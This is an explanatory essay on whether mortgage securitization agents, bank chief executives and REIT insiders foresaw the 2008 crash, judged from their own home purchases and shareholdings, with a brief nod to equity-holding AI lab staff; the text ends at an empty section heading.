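# What bank insiders believed and owned before the 2008 financial crisis, and what it implies for AI labs

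## The 2008 crisis, its insiders and what their own money can show

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 started in the American housing market. House prices across twenty metropolitan areas rose 100 percent between 2000 and 2006, then fell more than 30 percent by 2011, according to *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014). Banks had lent against those houses, turned the loans into securities, and kept many of the securities, financing them largely with borrowed money. As prices fell, borrowers defaulted and the securities lost value. JPMorgan Chase took over the investment bank Bear Stearns in an assisted sale in March 2008. Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, went bankrupt that September, the government rescued the insurer AIG, and a deep recession followed.

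Insiders' own finances fit badly with the belief behind much of the anger after the crisis, that they saw the crash coming and left others to pay for it. Insiders here are people whose jobs gave them better information about mortgages and banks than outsiders had. Cheng and colleagues found that many of the mid-level managers who packaged mortgages bought more housing for themselves during the boom. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) notes that Bear Stearns executives were major investors in two of the firm's own hedge funds, which reported enormous losses on mortgage securities in June 2007. Bank chief executives mostly held on to their shares and lost fortunes, which *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) takes as a sign that the crisis surprised them.

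Other economists have examined the shares executives sold before the crash and the cash they had already taken out, and reached a more critical conclusion. The dispute also matters for artificial intelligence companies, because their employees hold large equity stakes while judging how safe their own products are.

### How a mortgage became a security

Securitization means pooling loans such as mortgages and selling investors claims on the pool's payments. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, trace the process from one party to the next.

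A household applies for a loan, sometimes through a broker. The lender checks the application, lends the money and soon sells the loan. It earns fees from the borrower and a margin on the sale. In one example, a lender sells loans with a balance of $100 million for $102 million because the buyer values the future interest.

The buyer is an issuing bank. Some issuing banks were Wall Street investment banks, and others were lenders that issued securities themselves. The issuing bank is responsible for checking the lender's work. It sells the pool of loans to a trust, a legal shell it sets up to keep the loans out of creditors' reach if the lender or the bank goes bankrupt. The trust issues securities, which the bank sells to investors for a fee plus anything they pay above face value. An issuer without deposits needs a loan while it assembles the pool. Its backer might lend $9 million against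 $10 million of mortgages, leaving the issuer to bear the first $1 million of any loss during that time.

The securities come in layers, called tranches. The bottom tranche takes losses first, then the one above it, and so on up. In deals built from subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit histories), the layers beneath the top tranche often made up more than 20 percent of the pool. Foote and colleagues point out that if each foreclosure recovers half of what the borrower owed, 40 percent of the borrowers could lose their homes before the holders of the top tranche lost any money.

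A rating agency such as Moody's estimates the likely losses and works out how thick that cushion must be for the top tranche to earn the highest grade, AAA. The issuing bank pays the agency for this opinion, although the investor relies on it. The investor may be a pension fund, which typically hires an asset manager and uses ratings to limit what the manager can buy. A servicer collects the monthly payments and chases late ones.

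Banks then repeated the process, pooling 90 to 100 low-rated tranches from different deals into a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, with a new AAA layer. The AAA label failed in this second round. About nine in ten AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs created in 2006 lost investors money, compared with fewer than one in ten of the AAA mortgage securities that banks created that year.

Subprime lending grew from $190 billion in 2001 to $625 billion in 2005, according to the industry figures that Ashcraft and Schuermann use, and the volume of subprime securities rose from 46 percent of new subprime loans to about 75 percent. At nearly every link in the chain, the seller knew more about the loans than the buyer did. One safeguard was the lender's promise to buy back loans it had misdescribed, but a thinly capitalized lender could not keep that promise for many loans at once.

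A lot of the risk stayed with the industry, even though the people at the front of the lending chain had formally passed it on. The firms that knew the business best were among those hurt most. Foote and colleagues report that six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 owned companies that made subprime loans.

Two groups of insiders recur in the research. Securitization agents were mid-level managers who issued, traded or invested in securitized mortgages, typically with titles like vice president or managing director. They priced these securities for a living. Chief executives and other top officers had less direct contact with the housing market and the loans, but they knew more about the bank as a whole and had far more money in its shares.

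### The dates

Cheng and colleagues define the boom as 2004 to 2006, when house prices were rising rapidly almost everywhere. *Anticipating the Financial Crisis* (Peydró, Akin and Marin, 2016) places the peak within that period, in the second quarter of 2006. So a banker who bought a house in the autumn of 2006 counts as a boom-time buyer, even though that was after the peak.

The usual crisis window for bank shares runs from July 2007 to December 2008. Fahlenbrach and Stulz chose it while acknowledging that the crisis continued afterward, with bank shares falling a good deal further in early 2009. By then investors had begun to worry that the government would nationalize banks, so share prices were a poor measure of the losses caused by executives' earlier choices. House prices peaked about a year before the window starts, so an executive who understood what falling prices would do to the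 bank had time to act, at least in principle.

### Bad incentives and mistaken beliefs

One set of explanations for why banks took on so much of this risk is based on incentives. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, concluded in January 2011 that pay systems had encouraged everyone from directors to mortgage brokers to make big bets with a huge upside and a limited downside. In one version of this explanation, which Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the Managerial Incentives Hypothesis, pay programs led executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders.

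Fahlenbrach and Stulz describe several ways bankers' pay and shareholdings could encourage risk-taking, though they go on to doubt them. Cash bonuses reward this year's profit and cannot fall below zero if that profit later proves illusory. Stock options gain value when the share price rises but can lose only a limited amount when it falls, so their holders may welcome volatility. In a bank funded mostly by borrowing, ordinary shares behave somewhat like options, because creditors absorb any losses beyond the shareholders' stake.

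The point about borrowed money has different implications from the complaint about bonuses. If creditors bear part of the loss, and taxpayers stand behind the creditors through deposit insurance and bailouts, then shareholders may want the bank to gamble. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. An executive can have perfect shareholder alignment (gaining and losing together with the shareholders, a different idea from aligning AI systems) and still run the bank in a way that is terrible for everyone else. Giving executives more stock would help with managers who enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, but it would not stop managers and shareholders from profiting together at the public's expense, and might make that problem worse.

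A competing explanation is that bankers were wrong about house prices. Foote and colleagues describe a "bubble fever" that infected both borrowers and lenders. If someone believes that prices will keep rising, much of what later looked dishonest or irrational makes sense. A lender can accept a borrower with bad credit, without checking their income, if the rising value of the house will cover the debt. The same belief leads households to buy the biggest house they can get and investors to eagerly buy the securities backed by these loans.

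Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, who wrote *A Crisis of Beliefs*, make a similar case in the World Economic Forum's *Two myths about the 2008 crisis*. They grant that the biggest banks correctly expected bailouts. But consumers, rating agencies and policymakers bet on housing too. Families with mortgages had no government guarantee, so the prospect of bailouts can hardly explain why they were as hopeful as their banks.

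Both explanations can be true at once, as Cheng and colleagues and Peydró and colleagues say. A lender with little reason to screen borrowers will screen even less if it also believes that prices never fall across the whole country. Bad incentives can even produce that mistaken belief, if people come to believe what is profitable for them. Foote and colleagues want to keep the explanations separate because they call for different remedies. If insiders cheated outsiders, regulators should demand disclosure and make lenders keep a share of the loans. If everyone shared a delusion, making lenders keep a share achieves nothing, because they expect to profit from it and will keep it willingly. This argument seems right, but it shows only that the two causes need different remedies, and a crisis with both causes would need a remedy for each.

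### Four states of mind

"Did they know?" is too blunt a question, because there were several different things to know.

Some people were unaware. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that even a very large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would not have caught his attention.

Others knew that some of the loans were bad. Lawsuits after the crisis turned up e-mails in which people who put together CDOs called mortgage securities garbage. But people could know these products were bad and still hold almost any opinion about where house prices were heading.

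Another group knew a crash was possible but thought it unlikely. In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated how subprime securities would perform if house prices fell 5 percent a year. They labeled the scenario "meltdown" and gave it a 5 percent probability.

A few people expected a crash. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had never traded mortgages, calculated with a colleague that house prices would have to drop by almost 40 percent to return to their long-run trend. He bet on a fall and made $15 billion. Michael Burry, a physician by training who ran a smaller fund, made a similar bet. Cheng and colleagues tested the "full awareness" hypothesis, which holds that securitization agents, like these investors, knew a large housing crash was likely and imminent.

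These states do not build on one another. Paulson based his forecast on a chart of past prices and needed no special knowledge of how lenders made loans. A trader who had seen hundreds of dreadful loans might still have counted on rising prices to rescue them all.

Cynicism, meaning knowingly taking a large risk because others will bear the loss, also does not fit neatly into one state. Someone who expects a crash and keeps selling mortgage securities is a clear case. But an executive who puts the chance of a crash at one in five can be cynical too. The bet pays off four times out of five, so the executive stays in, keeps the shares and perhaps buys a beach house, while knowingly running a 20 percent chance of a disaster that will land mostly on other people. Because this is enough for moral hazard, evidence that insiders did not expect a crash does less to clear them than it first appears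 to.

### Sincere does not mean reasonable

Sincere optimism means really believing that the risk is small, whether or not that belief is justified.

Plenty of public evidence contradicted the optimists. Foote and colleagues cite a widely circulated calculation by the economist Robert Shiller that American house prices rose by less than 1 percent a year, after inflation, between 1890 and 2004. They see nothing in the historical record to justify even the 5 percent a year, before inflation, that industry analysts used as their baseline. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission listed warning signs, including the surge in risky lending and household mortgage debt, and judged the crisis avoidable. Gennaioli and Shleifer argue that bankers' optimism about housing was sincere, but that the danger was still foreseeable.

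Not everyone agrees that insiders should have seen the bubble. Cheng and colleagues leave open that a person who weighed all the available information rationally might still have missed it. Foote and colleagues add that even at the peak, economic theory gave no clear prediction and academic economists were arguing over whether prices made sense. Paulson's arithmetic was easy, but some easy arithmetic always points to a crash, and in hindsight people pick out the sums that came true. Even if insiders were sincere, their judgment could still have been poor, just as an engineer can honestly believe in a bad bridge.

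### Inferring a belief from a purchase

In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, of AIG's financial products unit, told investors that it was hard to see a scenario "within any kind of realm of reason" in which the firm lost a single dollar on its mortgage CDO transactions. He might have said this because he believed it or because he wanted to calm shareholders. Bankers' conduct at work is not much better evidence of what they believed, since their pay pushed them toward the deals whatever they privately thought.

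Hence the interest in their private finances. A revealed belief is one that an observer infers from what a person does with their own money. The argument runs from "she bought the asset" or "he kept it" to "she or he did not expect the crash", and it needs five premises:

1. The asset loses value if the feared event happens.
2. The person is free to trade it.
3. The person holds no offsetting position somewhere else.
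4. No stronger motive explains the choice.
5. There is a comparison group of similar people without the inside knowledge.

Homes do well on several of these criteria. A house loses value in a housing crash more or less by definition, and it makes up a large part of most households' wealth, including that of mid-level bankers. A buyer who borrows nearly the whole price can leave some of the loss with the lender, so Cheng and colleagues also examine how much their bankers borrowed. Selling the family home is expensive and disruptive, so bankers who foresaw a crash might well have kept theirs. But nobody has to buy a second home or move to a more expensive one, so the study gives most weight to those purchases.

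Hidden hedges are harder to rule out, because public records show a person's houses but not the rest of their balance sheet. A banker could have bought a villa and also bet against housing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely to matter much. Repeated attempts to create a market for betting on house prices had failed to attract traders. Bankers could have bet against homebuilders' shares, but those shares track the value of any particular house only loosely, and someone who bets against a boom can be ruined if it lasts too long.

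The weakest premise in using home purchases to infer beliefs is that people bought because of what they expected prices to do. People also buy houses to live in and show off, and securitization agents had large bonuses to spend. The study therefore compares them with stock analysts who worked for similar finance firms but did not follow homebuilders, and with lawyers who did not practice real estate law. The analysts had good bonus years too, so they help separate the effect of money from the effect of belief. No comparison group can make up for the fact that these bankers were not subprime borrowers. Their homes reveal what they thought about house prices in general, but very little about what they thought of the loans they were packaging.

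Unlike a house, employer shares don't provide somewhere to live, and a chief executive's stake can be worth far more than a year's pay. Executives may not have been free to sell, however, because many companies set ownership targets, typically three to five times base salary. Fahlenbrach and Stulz report that the median chief executive in their sample held shares worth more than 25 times base salary, so these targets account for only a small part of what executives kept.

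The law constrains insiders more than the targets do. Insiders may not trade on important information that the public lacks, and heavy selling by a chief executive looks bad to shareholders. Peydró and colleagues draw on a model in which a well-informed insider facing these limits sells early, stops well before the crash to avoid prosecution, and leaves a good deal unsold. If that model is right, an executive who still held a large stake in 2007 might have been surprised by the crash, or might already have sold as much as was safe.

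The other premises are doubtful for shares as well. An executive could have expected a housing crash but kept the stock because they believed the bank had sold its bad loans. Peydró and colleagues cannot see trades in instruments that the bank did not issue, such as credit default swaps, which pay out when a security defaults. People also hold their employer's stock out of loyalty, which is the reason Cheng and colleagues give for preferring to study homes. No outsider has a stake comparable to a chief executive's in the same bank, so researchers have to compare executives across banks, or top executives with less well-informed directors.

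Insiders' decisions about their own homes are clearer evidence of what they thought about house prices than their shareholdings are. Their shares are more direct evidence of what they thought about their bank, but that evidence is much noisier.

### How far one purchase should move a doubter

Suppose an observer thinks a securitization agent is equally likely to be a believer, who thinks housing is safe, or a cynic, who expects a crash. The agent then buys a second home. How much should the purchase change the observer's estimate?

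The numbers that follow are invented. Say that 12 in 100 believers buy a second home or trade up in a given year. A cynic has less reason to, but cynics like beach houses too, so say that 8 in 100 of them do it anyway, for pleasure. (The scale is realistic. Among the homeowners whom Cheng and colleagues followed, bankers and comparison groups alike, there were between about 5 and 12 such purchases per 100 people in each boom year.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says to multiply the prior odds by the ratio of those two rates:

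odds of believer to cynic = (50 ÷ 50) × (12 ÷ 8) = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60 percent, so the purchase has moved the observer from 50 percent to 60 percent. That is some evidence, but far from proof. Not buying would move the observer even less, to about a 51 percent probability that the insider is a cynic, because most people of either type buy nothing in a given year.

The result depends mostly on how often a cynic would buy a home for pleasure. If only 2 in 100 cynics would, a purchase raises the probability that the executive was a believer from 50 to 86 percent. But the milder cynic described earlier, who sees a one-in-five chance of a crash that others will pay for, might buy nearly as often as a believer. If that rate is, say, 11 in 100, the probability rises only from 50 to 52 percent. Home purchases can therefore count against the theory that insiders expected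 a crash, but they are very weak evidence against the theory that insiders knew they were gambling.

Observing more people strengthens the evidence, up to a point. Suppose that 300 homeowners are either all believers or all cynics, that they decide independently, and that 36 of them buy in a year, which is exactly the believers' rate. With the original rates of 12 in 100 for believers and 8 in 100 for cynics, the probability that they are believers rises to about 95 percent. This is a reason to study hundreds of bankers instead of telling stories about one. But the calculation depends on the cynics' rate being 8 in 100, and nobody knows the true rate. If big bonuses would have led cynics to buy 12 times in 100 as well, the ratio is 1, and the observer learns nothing from the purchases, however many there are.

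## Did securitization professionals avoid housing in their own lives?

On average, they did not. Cheng and colleagues traced the home purchases and sales of 400 securitization agents from 2000 to 2010. During the boom, these agents bought second homes and moved to more expensive ones at least as often as stock analysts and lawyers who had no special knowledge of mortgages. Few of them sold before prices fell. These transactions are unusually direct evidence of what mortgage professionals privately expected of house prices. But some of the findings rest on a few dozen purchases, and the results were much clearer in the comparison with analysts than in the one with lawyers.

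If the full awareness hypothesis were true, and the agents knew that a large crash was coming, they should have differed from the other two groups in at least one of four ways:

1. They sold homes or moved to cheaper ones in 2004–2006 (market timing).
2. They bought fewer second homes, and moved to more expensive homes less often, in those years (caution).
3. Their housing trades earned better returns over the whole cycle (performance).
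4. The homes they did buy cost less relative to their incomes (conservative consumption).

### The people and the property records

Cheng and colleagues took the agents' names from the attendee list of the industry's largest conference, held by the American Securitization Forum in late January 2006. They sampled 613 of the roughly 1,760 people registered, deliberately taking more from 17 firms at the center of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and the mortgage lender Countrywide. They then removed anyone who worked on other kinds of debt, such as credit cards, was not a mid-level manager, lived abroad, or could not be confidently identified in public records. The 400 who remained, one of whom ran a trading group for nonprime mortgages at Wells Fargo, came from 176 firms. Of these people, 161 worked for issuers of securities (the "sell side") and 239 for investors (the "buy side").

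For comparison, Cheng and colleagues drew 400 analysts at random from the 2,978 who covered large American companies outside homebuilding. They also picked 400 lawyers outside real estate law, matching them to the securitization agents by age and work location. The median age in each group was in the mid-forties in 2011.

The housing histories came from LexisNexis, a commercial database of deeds, property tax assessments, mortgage records and other public documents. The researchers also looked for homes that a person held through a spouse or a family trust. The database covers people who never owned a home, and the researchers could also see when an owner neither bought nor sold. This matters because cautious people respond to a bubble mainly by not buying.

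The conference list is biased because it covers only people who were still in the business in early 2006. It would omit anyone who had foreseen the crash and left the industry by then.

### Few agents sold before prices fell

A home counted as divested if its owner sold it and did not buy another within six months before or after the sale. In 2004, 2005 and 2006, the agents divested 4.0, 2.4 and 3.0 homes per 100 homeowners. The analysts divested more than the agents in every year, at 5.0, 4.4 and 4.0, while the lawyers' rate went from 3.4 to 6.0 to 1.9. After adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, the study found no sign that the agents were getting out of housing early.

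This is weak evidence by itself, because moving is costly and someone who is sure a crash is coming may not know when. The stronger test is whether agents kept buying homes.

### They bought more, most clearly in 2005

The study measures buying with a transaction intensity, which is the number of transactions of one type in a year divided by the number of people who could have made one. For second homes and trade-ups (selling one home and buying a more expensive one), those people are everyone who owned a home at the start of the year or bought a first home during it.

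In 2005 there were 290 such homeowners among the agents, according to the supplementary tables that Cheng and colleagues published with the paper. They made about 35 purchases of these two kinds:

35 ÷ 290 = 0.121

The same calculation gives 19 ÷ 270 = 0.070 for analysts and 26 ÷ 316 = 0.082 for lawyers. The rates for all three boom years, per 100 homeowners, were:

| Year | Securitization agents | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
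|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

Agents lead in every row of the table, although the full awareness hypothesis predicts that they would trail. But the counts are small. In the paper's most striking result, agents made 35 home purchases in 2005, about 15 more than they would have made at the analysts' rate.

The raw gap of 15 homes between securitization agents and analysts in 2005 is borderline evidence of a real difference. The difference is much clearer after adjusting for age and for already owning several homes. More of the analysts were multiple owners, who buy more often, so comparing like with like widens the gap from about 5 purchases per 100 homeowners to 6.8. If the two groups behaved alike, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The adjusted gaps for 2004 and 2006 also point toward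 more buying by agents, but neither is statistically significant at the one-in-twenty threshold used here.

The evidence is weaker when agents are compared with lawyers. The adjusted difference isn't significant in any of the three boom years alone. When Cheng and colleagues pooled 2004 and 2005, agents made 3.6 more purchases per 100 homeowners a year than lawyers, a significant difference. The gap for 2006 and 2007 combined was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

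Agents were already buying more than both other groups in 2002, before the period Cheng and colleagues call the boom, with 11.3 purchases per 100 homeowners against 7.5 for analysts and 7.2 for lawyers. Part of the gap may therefore reflect something longer-lasting about agents, such as faster-rising pay or a taste for property. Among the 78 agents and 136 analysts who worked at the same 19 firms, agents bought significantly more in 2002–2003 and 2006–2007, but not in 2004–2005.

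So the claim that agents were unusually bullish at the height of the boom is only moderately well supported. The weaker claim that they were not unusually cautious has better support, because none of the comparisons for those years showed them to be more cautious than other groups.

### Southern California and New York

House prices in Los Angeles rose more than 170 percent between 2000 and 2006, then fell more than 40 percent by the end of 2011. In New York they rose more than 110 percent, then fell more than 20 percent. If securitization professionals could recognize a bubble, those in Los Angeles should have been more careful than those in New York.

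Securitization agents were less careful about housing than analysts were. In 2004–2005, agents in the New York area who already owned property made 5.5 more purchases a year per 100 homeowners than analysts there. In Southern California, they made 21.8 more. In a single model of both regions that allows for differences between the regions and between the professions, the agents' lead over analysts was 11.3 purchases larger in Southern California than in New York, a statistically significant difference.

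The California result comes from just 52 people. Few of them can have been analysts, because analysts as a group owned only about 28 properties in the region over the whole decade. Agents did not buy significantly more than lawyers in either place. But California agents bought significantly more second homes than New York agents in 2004–2005, in a comparison that excluded analysts. The most likely explanation is that people who saw prices soar around them became more confident that prices would keep rising.

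### How their trades turned out

These tests could miss an agent who bought early in the boom and sold at the top, so "Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" also measures how each person's housing trades performed from 2000 to 2010.

The performance index measures whether a person's home trades improved their return. The calculation starts with the homes the person owned at the beginning of 2000, plus an imaginary cash account that earns the Treasury bill rate and holds enough money to pay for every home they later bought. It then tracks their actual purchases and sales, revaluing each home every quarter with a local price index. The index is the difference between the resulting return and what the person would have earned by keeping the original homes and never trading.

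Securitization agents' housing portfolios returned 32.8 percent, but would have returned 36.6 percent if the agents had not traded. Trading therefore lowered their return by 3.8 percentage points, compared with about 2 points each for analysts and lawyers. After adjusting for age, Cheng and colleagues found that agents' trading underperformed analysts' by 2.7 points, which is statistically significant, and lawyers' by 1.8 points, which is not.

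The sizes of these figures mean little, because the imaginary cash dilutes every gain and loss. Halving everyone's cash doubled the gap with analysts to 5.5 points, but its statistical significance did not change. The direction of the gap matters, because people who were knowingly riding the bubble should have come out ahead, and the agents came out behind.

Between the end of 2006 and the end of 2010, agents' portfolios lost 7.4 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for analysts and 8.1 percent for lawyers. Working in mortgages did not visibly protect the agents in the bust, but they did no worse than lawyers of the same age in the same places.

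Among the securitization agents, trading cost those on the sell side 7.2 points and those on the buy side only 1.6, a gap of 6 points after adjustment. This doesn't fit the popular account of the crisis, in which the real cynics were the people selling mortgage securities, who knew what was in them.

The second comparison sorted agents by how their employers' shares performed between July 2007 and December 2008. Staff at the worst-performing third of firms, which included Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, did 6.7 points worse than staff at the best-performing third, which included Wells Fargo and the asset manager BlackRock. If staff at the failing firms foresaw the crisis, they did not use that knowledge to protect their own houses.

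The sell-side agents' poor showing owed a lot to a few people with expensive homes, because the main calculation gives more weight to people with more valuable portfolios. When Cheng and colleagues instead gave every home the same starting value, the gap between sell side and buy side shrank from 6 points to 1.8 and was no longer statistically significant. The gap between the worst and best firms fell to 4.8 points and became borderline significant, while the gap between agents and analysts barely changed. These results are too weak to show that sellers were more deluded than buyers, but the popular account requires sellers to have done better, and they did not in either version.

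### Big bonuses

The comparison with analysts only partly answers the objection that agents bought more houses because they were getting richer. The paper matched many of the purchases to federal data on mortgage applications, which record the borrower's income. Among agents who bought homes, average income rose 37 percent, from $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. Among analysts it rose 16 percent, from a higher starting point. The samples are too small to show that agents' incomes grew faster, but if they did, higher income could explain some of the extra buying.

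The fourth test tries to avoid this problem by comparing the price of each home with the buyer's income. An agent who expected a crash should also have expected bonuses to disappear, and so should have bought a modest home. But agents paid an average of 3.2 times their income in 2000–2003 and 3.4 times in 2004–2006. Over the same periods, the average went from 2.9 to 3.1 for analysts and from 2.9 to 3.3 for lawyers.

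This is the weakest of the four tests. It covers only 73 agents and 45 analysts in the boom years, and the income on a mortgage application often leaves out things like stock options. The test found no restraint, but its margin of error is wide enough that agents could have cut back by about 0.7 times their annual income, relative to analysts, without the test detecting it.

The timing of the purchases answers the bonus objection better than the income data does. A bonus explains how an agent could afford a second home in 2005, but not why an agent who was sure of an imminent crash would buy one then, when they could have rented in the same place for a couple of years and paid much less. Someone rich enough might not have cared about the difference. But at an average purchase price of about $760,000, most of these agents had several years' salary tied up in housing, so a 30 percent fall in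 prices would have mattered to them.

### Homes to enjoy, and homes to rent out

People also buy houses for pleasure and status, and excluding first homes does not rule out those motives. The paper gives two pieces of evidence that the purchases were partly investments.

Cheng and colleagues found that the second homes securitization agents bought in 2004–2005 were 18 percentage points more likely to be condominiums than the ones analysts bought, and no farther from the buyers' other homes. The researchers suggest that the agents meant to rent these condominiums out. But the agents may have used them as vacation homes or as places to stay near work, and the records do not show who lived there.

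Someone who knew prices would fall but wanted a house anyway would presumably plan to keep it for many years. The 134 agents who bought homes in 2004–2006 sold about 30 of them between 2007 and 2009. The 105 analysts who bought in the same years sold 11, and the 109 lawyers sold 9. The authors conclude that many agents had counted on incomes that did not last.

The contrast is real but affects a minority of homes. At the end of 2010, securitization agents still owned 74 percent of the properties they had bought in the boom, compared with 80 percent for the other two groups. Keeping most of them is as consistent with liking their homes as with optimism about prices.

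### Leaving the loss with the lender

Agents' work required them to understand mortgage default, so they could have bought homes with tiny down payments and planned to leave any large loss with their lenders. But the typical agent borrowed about 80 percent of the purchase price, the same as the typical analyst, and that share did not rise during the boom. Both groups paid similar interest rates.

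In some states, a lender whose borrower defaults can take the house but generally cannot pursue the borrower's other assets. A buyer planning for a possible default would favor those states. The study also found that agents were no more likely than analysts to buy second or more expensive homes there, after adjusting for where people already owned property.

Finally, agents could have bought normally and then pulled their money out by borrowing more against the house. Agents who refinanced in 2005 increased their debts somewhat, while analysts did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Borrowing more would also have been an odd way to protect themselves, because lenders who make second loans against a house can often go after the borrower's savings too, even in states that shield people from the original mortgage lender.

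Together these checks make it unlikely that agents as a group were gambling with their lenders' money when they bought their own homes. A buyer who put 20 percent down on a $760,000 home stood to lose about $150,000 before the lender lost anything.

### Hidden hedges

The property records cannot rule out hidden bets against housing, but Cheng and colleagues point out that betting against the shares of homebuilders or property companies is difficult in practice. The investor must borrow the shares, pay for the loan, and return them if the owner asks, possibly at the worst moment. These difficulties are good reasons to think that few mid-level managers bet enough to offset owning a house, but they do not amount to a test. Cheng and colleagues could do less about the possibility of hidden bets than about any other objection.

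### Sales after people lost their jobs

In 2007 and 2008, securitization agents divested more homes than analysts did. In 2008, they divested 6.1 per 100 homeowners, compared with 3.8 for analysts. This is the only pattern that looks a little like foresight, and it appears late. Perhaps the agents had ridden the bubble and were selling before the worst of the crash.

To check, Cheng and colleagues looked at the online résumés of 399 agents and analysts who owned homes. If agents were selling because of what they knew, then the ones who kept their jobs should also have sold more than their counterparts. They hardly did. Among people who stayed in their jobs, agents sold 7.3 homes per 100 homeowners a year, and analysts sold 6.1. Among people who left a job that year, agents sold 18.7 and analysts 7.1. (These figures cover all sales, including those where the owner bought another home.)

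The authors take this as a sign that agents had overextended themselves and had to sell when they lost their income, which fits the earlier finding about homes bought in the boom. But the résumés show only that someone's employment at a firm ended, and the authors counted any such ending as a job loss. If analysts were mostly moving to better jobs while agents were mostly losing theirs in a collapsing industry, agents would have sold more even if they were no more overextended than analysts. Under either explanation, the agents' sales look like distress selling rather than foresight.

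### The real estate lawyers in the first draft

The published paper shows that securitization agents did not act as though they expected a crash, but not whether they should have expected one. An earlier version included an attempt to answer that question.

In a preliminary draft from April 2012, Cheng and colleagues compared three explanations of the crisis: bad incentives, bad models and bad luck. The bad-luck view holds that nobody could have predicted what happened. To test it, they chose 81 real estate lawyers as a group that knew housing well but was not involved in the mortgage business.

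Between 2004 and 2010, these real estate lawyers' housing trades outperformed those of the securitization managers by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on how the authors valued the homes. They also beat other lawyers by 2.1 to 2.3 points, which suggests that their advantage did not come just from lawyers being careful. None of the real estate lawyers who did not own a home bought a first one in 2004 or 2005, at the height of the boom. The authors concluded that an informed outsider could have been wary, and that the managers' beliefs were therefore distorted and not merely unlucky.

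This result is weakly supported. Only about 23 of the real estate lawyers did not own a home in those years. The lawyers who owned homes were about as likely as anyone else to buy a second or more expensive one. After adjustment for age, the performance gap between managers and real estate lawyers was only borderline significant.

The draft also shows how much small samples can mislead. Among the 207 securitization managers it covered, those without a home were more than twice as likely as lawyers outside real estate to buy a first one in 2005, which the authors cited as evidence of recklessness. In the final sample of 400 securitization agents and 400 lawyers, the order reversed, with 13.2 first-home purchases per 100 non-owners among agents and 19.2 among lawyers. The draft found no difference in trading performance between managers and analysts, while the final paper found a 2.7-point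 difference. The finding on second homes and trade-ups in 2005 barely changed, with 12.2 purchases per 100 homeowners in the draft and 12.1 in the final version.

By March 2013, the abstract of Cheng and colleagues' working paper no longer mentioned real estate lawyers, and the 2014 article has no such group. Dropping the lawyers removed the strongest evidence that the agents' error was unreasonable, and the published version leaves open whether it was.

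### Property company insiders who did sell

Another study found insiders who seem to have sold early. *Did Real Estate Professionals Anticipate the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis?* (Shen, Hui and Fan, 2021) examined trades made from 1996 to 2010 by managers, directors and employees of real estate investment trusts (REITs), companies that own or finance property and sell ordinary shares to investors. The data came from the reports that American law requires such insiders to file when they trade their own company's stock.

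REIT insiders cut their holdings significantly from as early as 2004, while house prices were still rising. They sold more aggressively than insiders at construction firms and other real estate companies. The authors conclude that REIT insiders anticipated both the end of the boom and the financial crisis, and moved their wealth out of property in time. For this group, they reject the biased-beliefs explanation they associate with Cheng and colleagues. They also found no sign that local market conditions affected the insiders' trading, whereas the securitization agents seem to have bought most eagerly where prices had risen fastest.

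The two studies concern different people and different assets, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. REIT managers value buildings, and many REITs own offices, shops or apartment blocks and have nothing to do with subprime loans. Securitization agents priced claims on thousands of mortgages at once, usually with a model. It is quite possible that the REIT managers noticed that property had become too expensive and the securitization agents did not.

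The REIT insiders may also have sold for reasons unrelated to any forecast. Executives sell shares for many reasons, and a person whose salary and savings both depend on property has good cause to sell some after a long rise. Selling in 2004 was also early for someone who knew what was coming in 2007. The comparison with other real estate firms helps rule out a general wave of selling, but Shen and colleagues report that insiders at those firms reduced their holdings as well. If so, the comparison group was not uninformed, and the difference between the groups is hard to interpret. Because a share sale in 2004 is consistent with many motives besides expecting a crash, it is weaker evidence of a person's beliefs than a house purchase in 2005, which is hard to reconcile with expecting one.

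If the REIT study is right, it mainly bears on the question that the real estate lawyers had raised. It would mean that people close to property could see the danger, which would make the securitization agents' optimism harder to excuse as the best anyone could have done, but no less sincere.

### What the purchases leave open

The agents were not subprime borrowers, so their purchases show little about what they expected of subprime housing. An agent could have expected a wave of defaults among poorer borrowers and still thought a $760,000 home in Connecticut was safe. Cheng and colleagues wrote in their 2013 abstract that, insofar as securitization led to careless lending, the average agent did not expect this to cause problems in the wider housing market.

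The study's findings also describe only the average agent. Even in 2005, at least 88 percent of the agents who owned homes bought neither a second home nor a more expensive one. A few dozen of them could have seen the crash coming without changing the group's figures much. The study is evidence against the idea that many people in the middle ranks of the mortgage business knew a crash was coming, but it can't show that any particular person didn't know.

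The paper also does not rule out the industry's pay as a cause, because Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot tell why the agents were unaware of the housing bubble. An agent whose bonus depended on rising house prices, and who came to believe they would rise, would have bought the same second home as an agent who reached that view by studying the data. When the paper came out, the Marginal Revolution post *Further evidence that the housing crisis was about screwy beliefs* presented it as evidence for mistaken beliefs and against moral hazard, but the paper does not separate the two that sharply.

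## Bank chief executives' shareholdings and what they lost

Chief executives who kept their bank's shares were betting on the bank, usually with far more money than securitization agents bet on house prices when they bought second homes in 2005. Fahlenbrach and Stulz added up what the chief executives of 95 large American banks owned at the end of 2006, compared it with how the banks did in the crisis, and estimated how much the executives lost. Banks whose chief executives had the most at stake did no better than the others, and possibly worse. The paper's evidence that these executives did not see the crash coming is fairly strong for 2007 and 2008, but it leaves out any shares they sold before 2007.

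### What they owned

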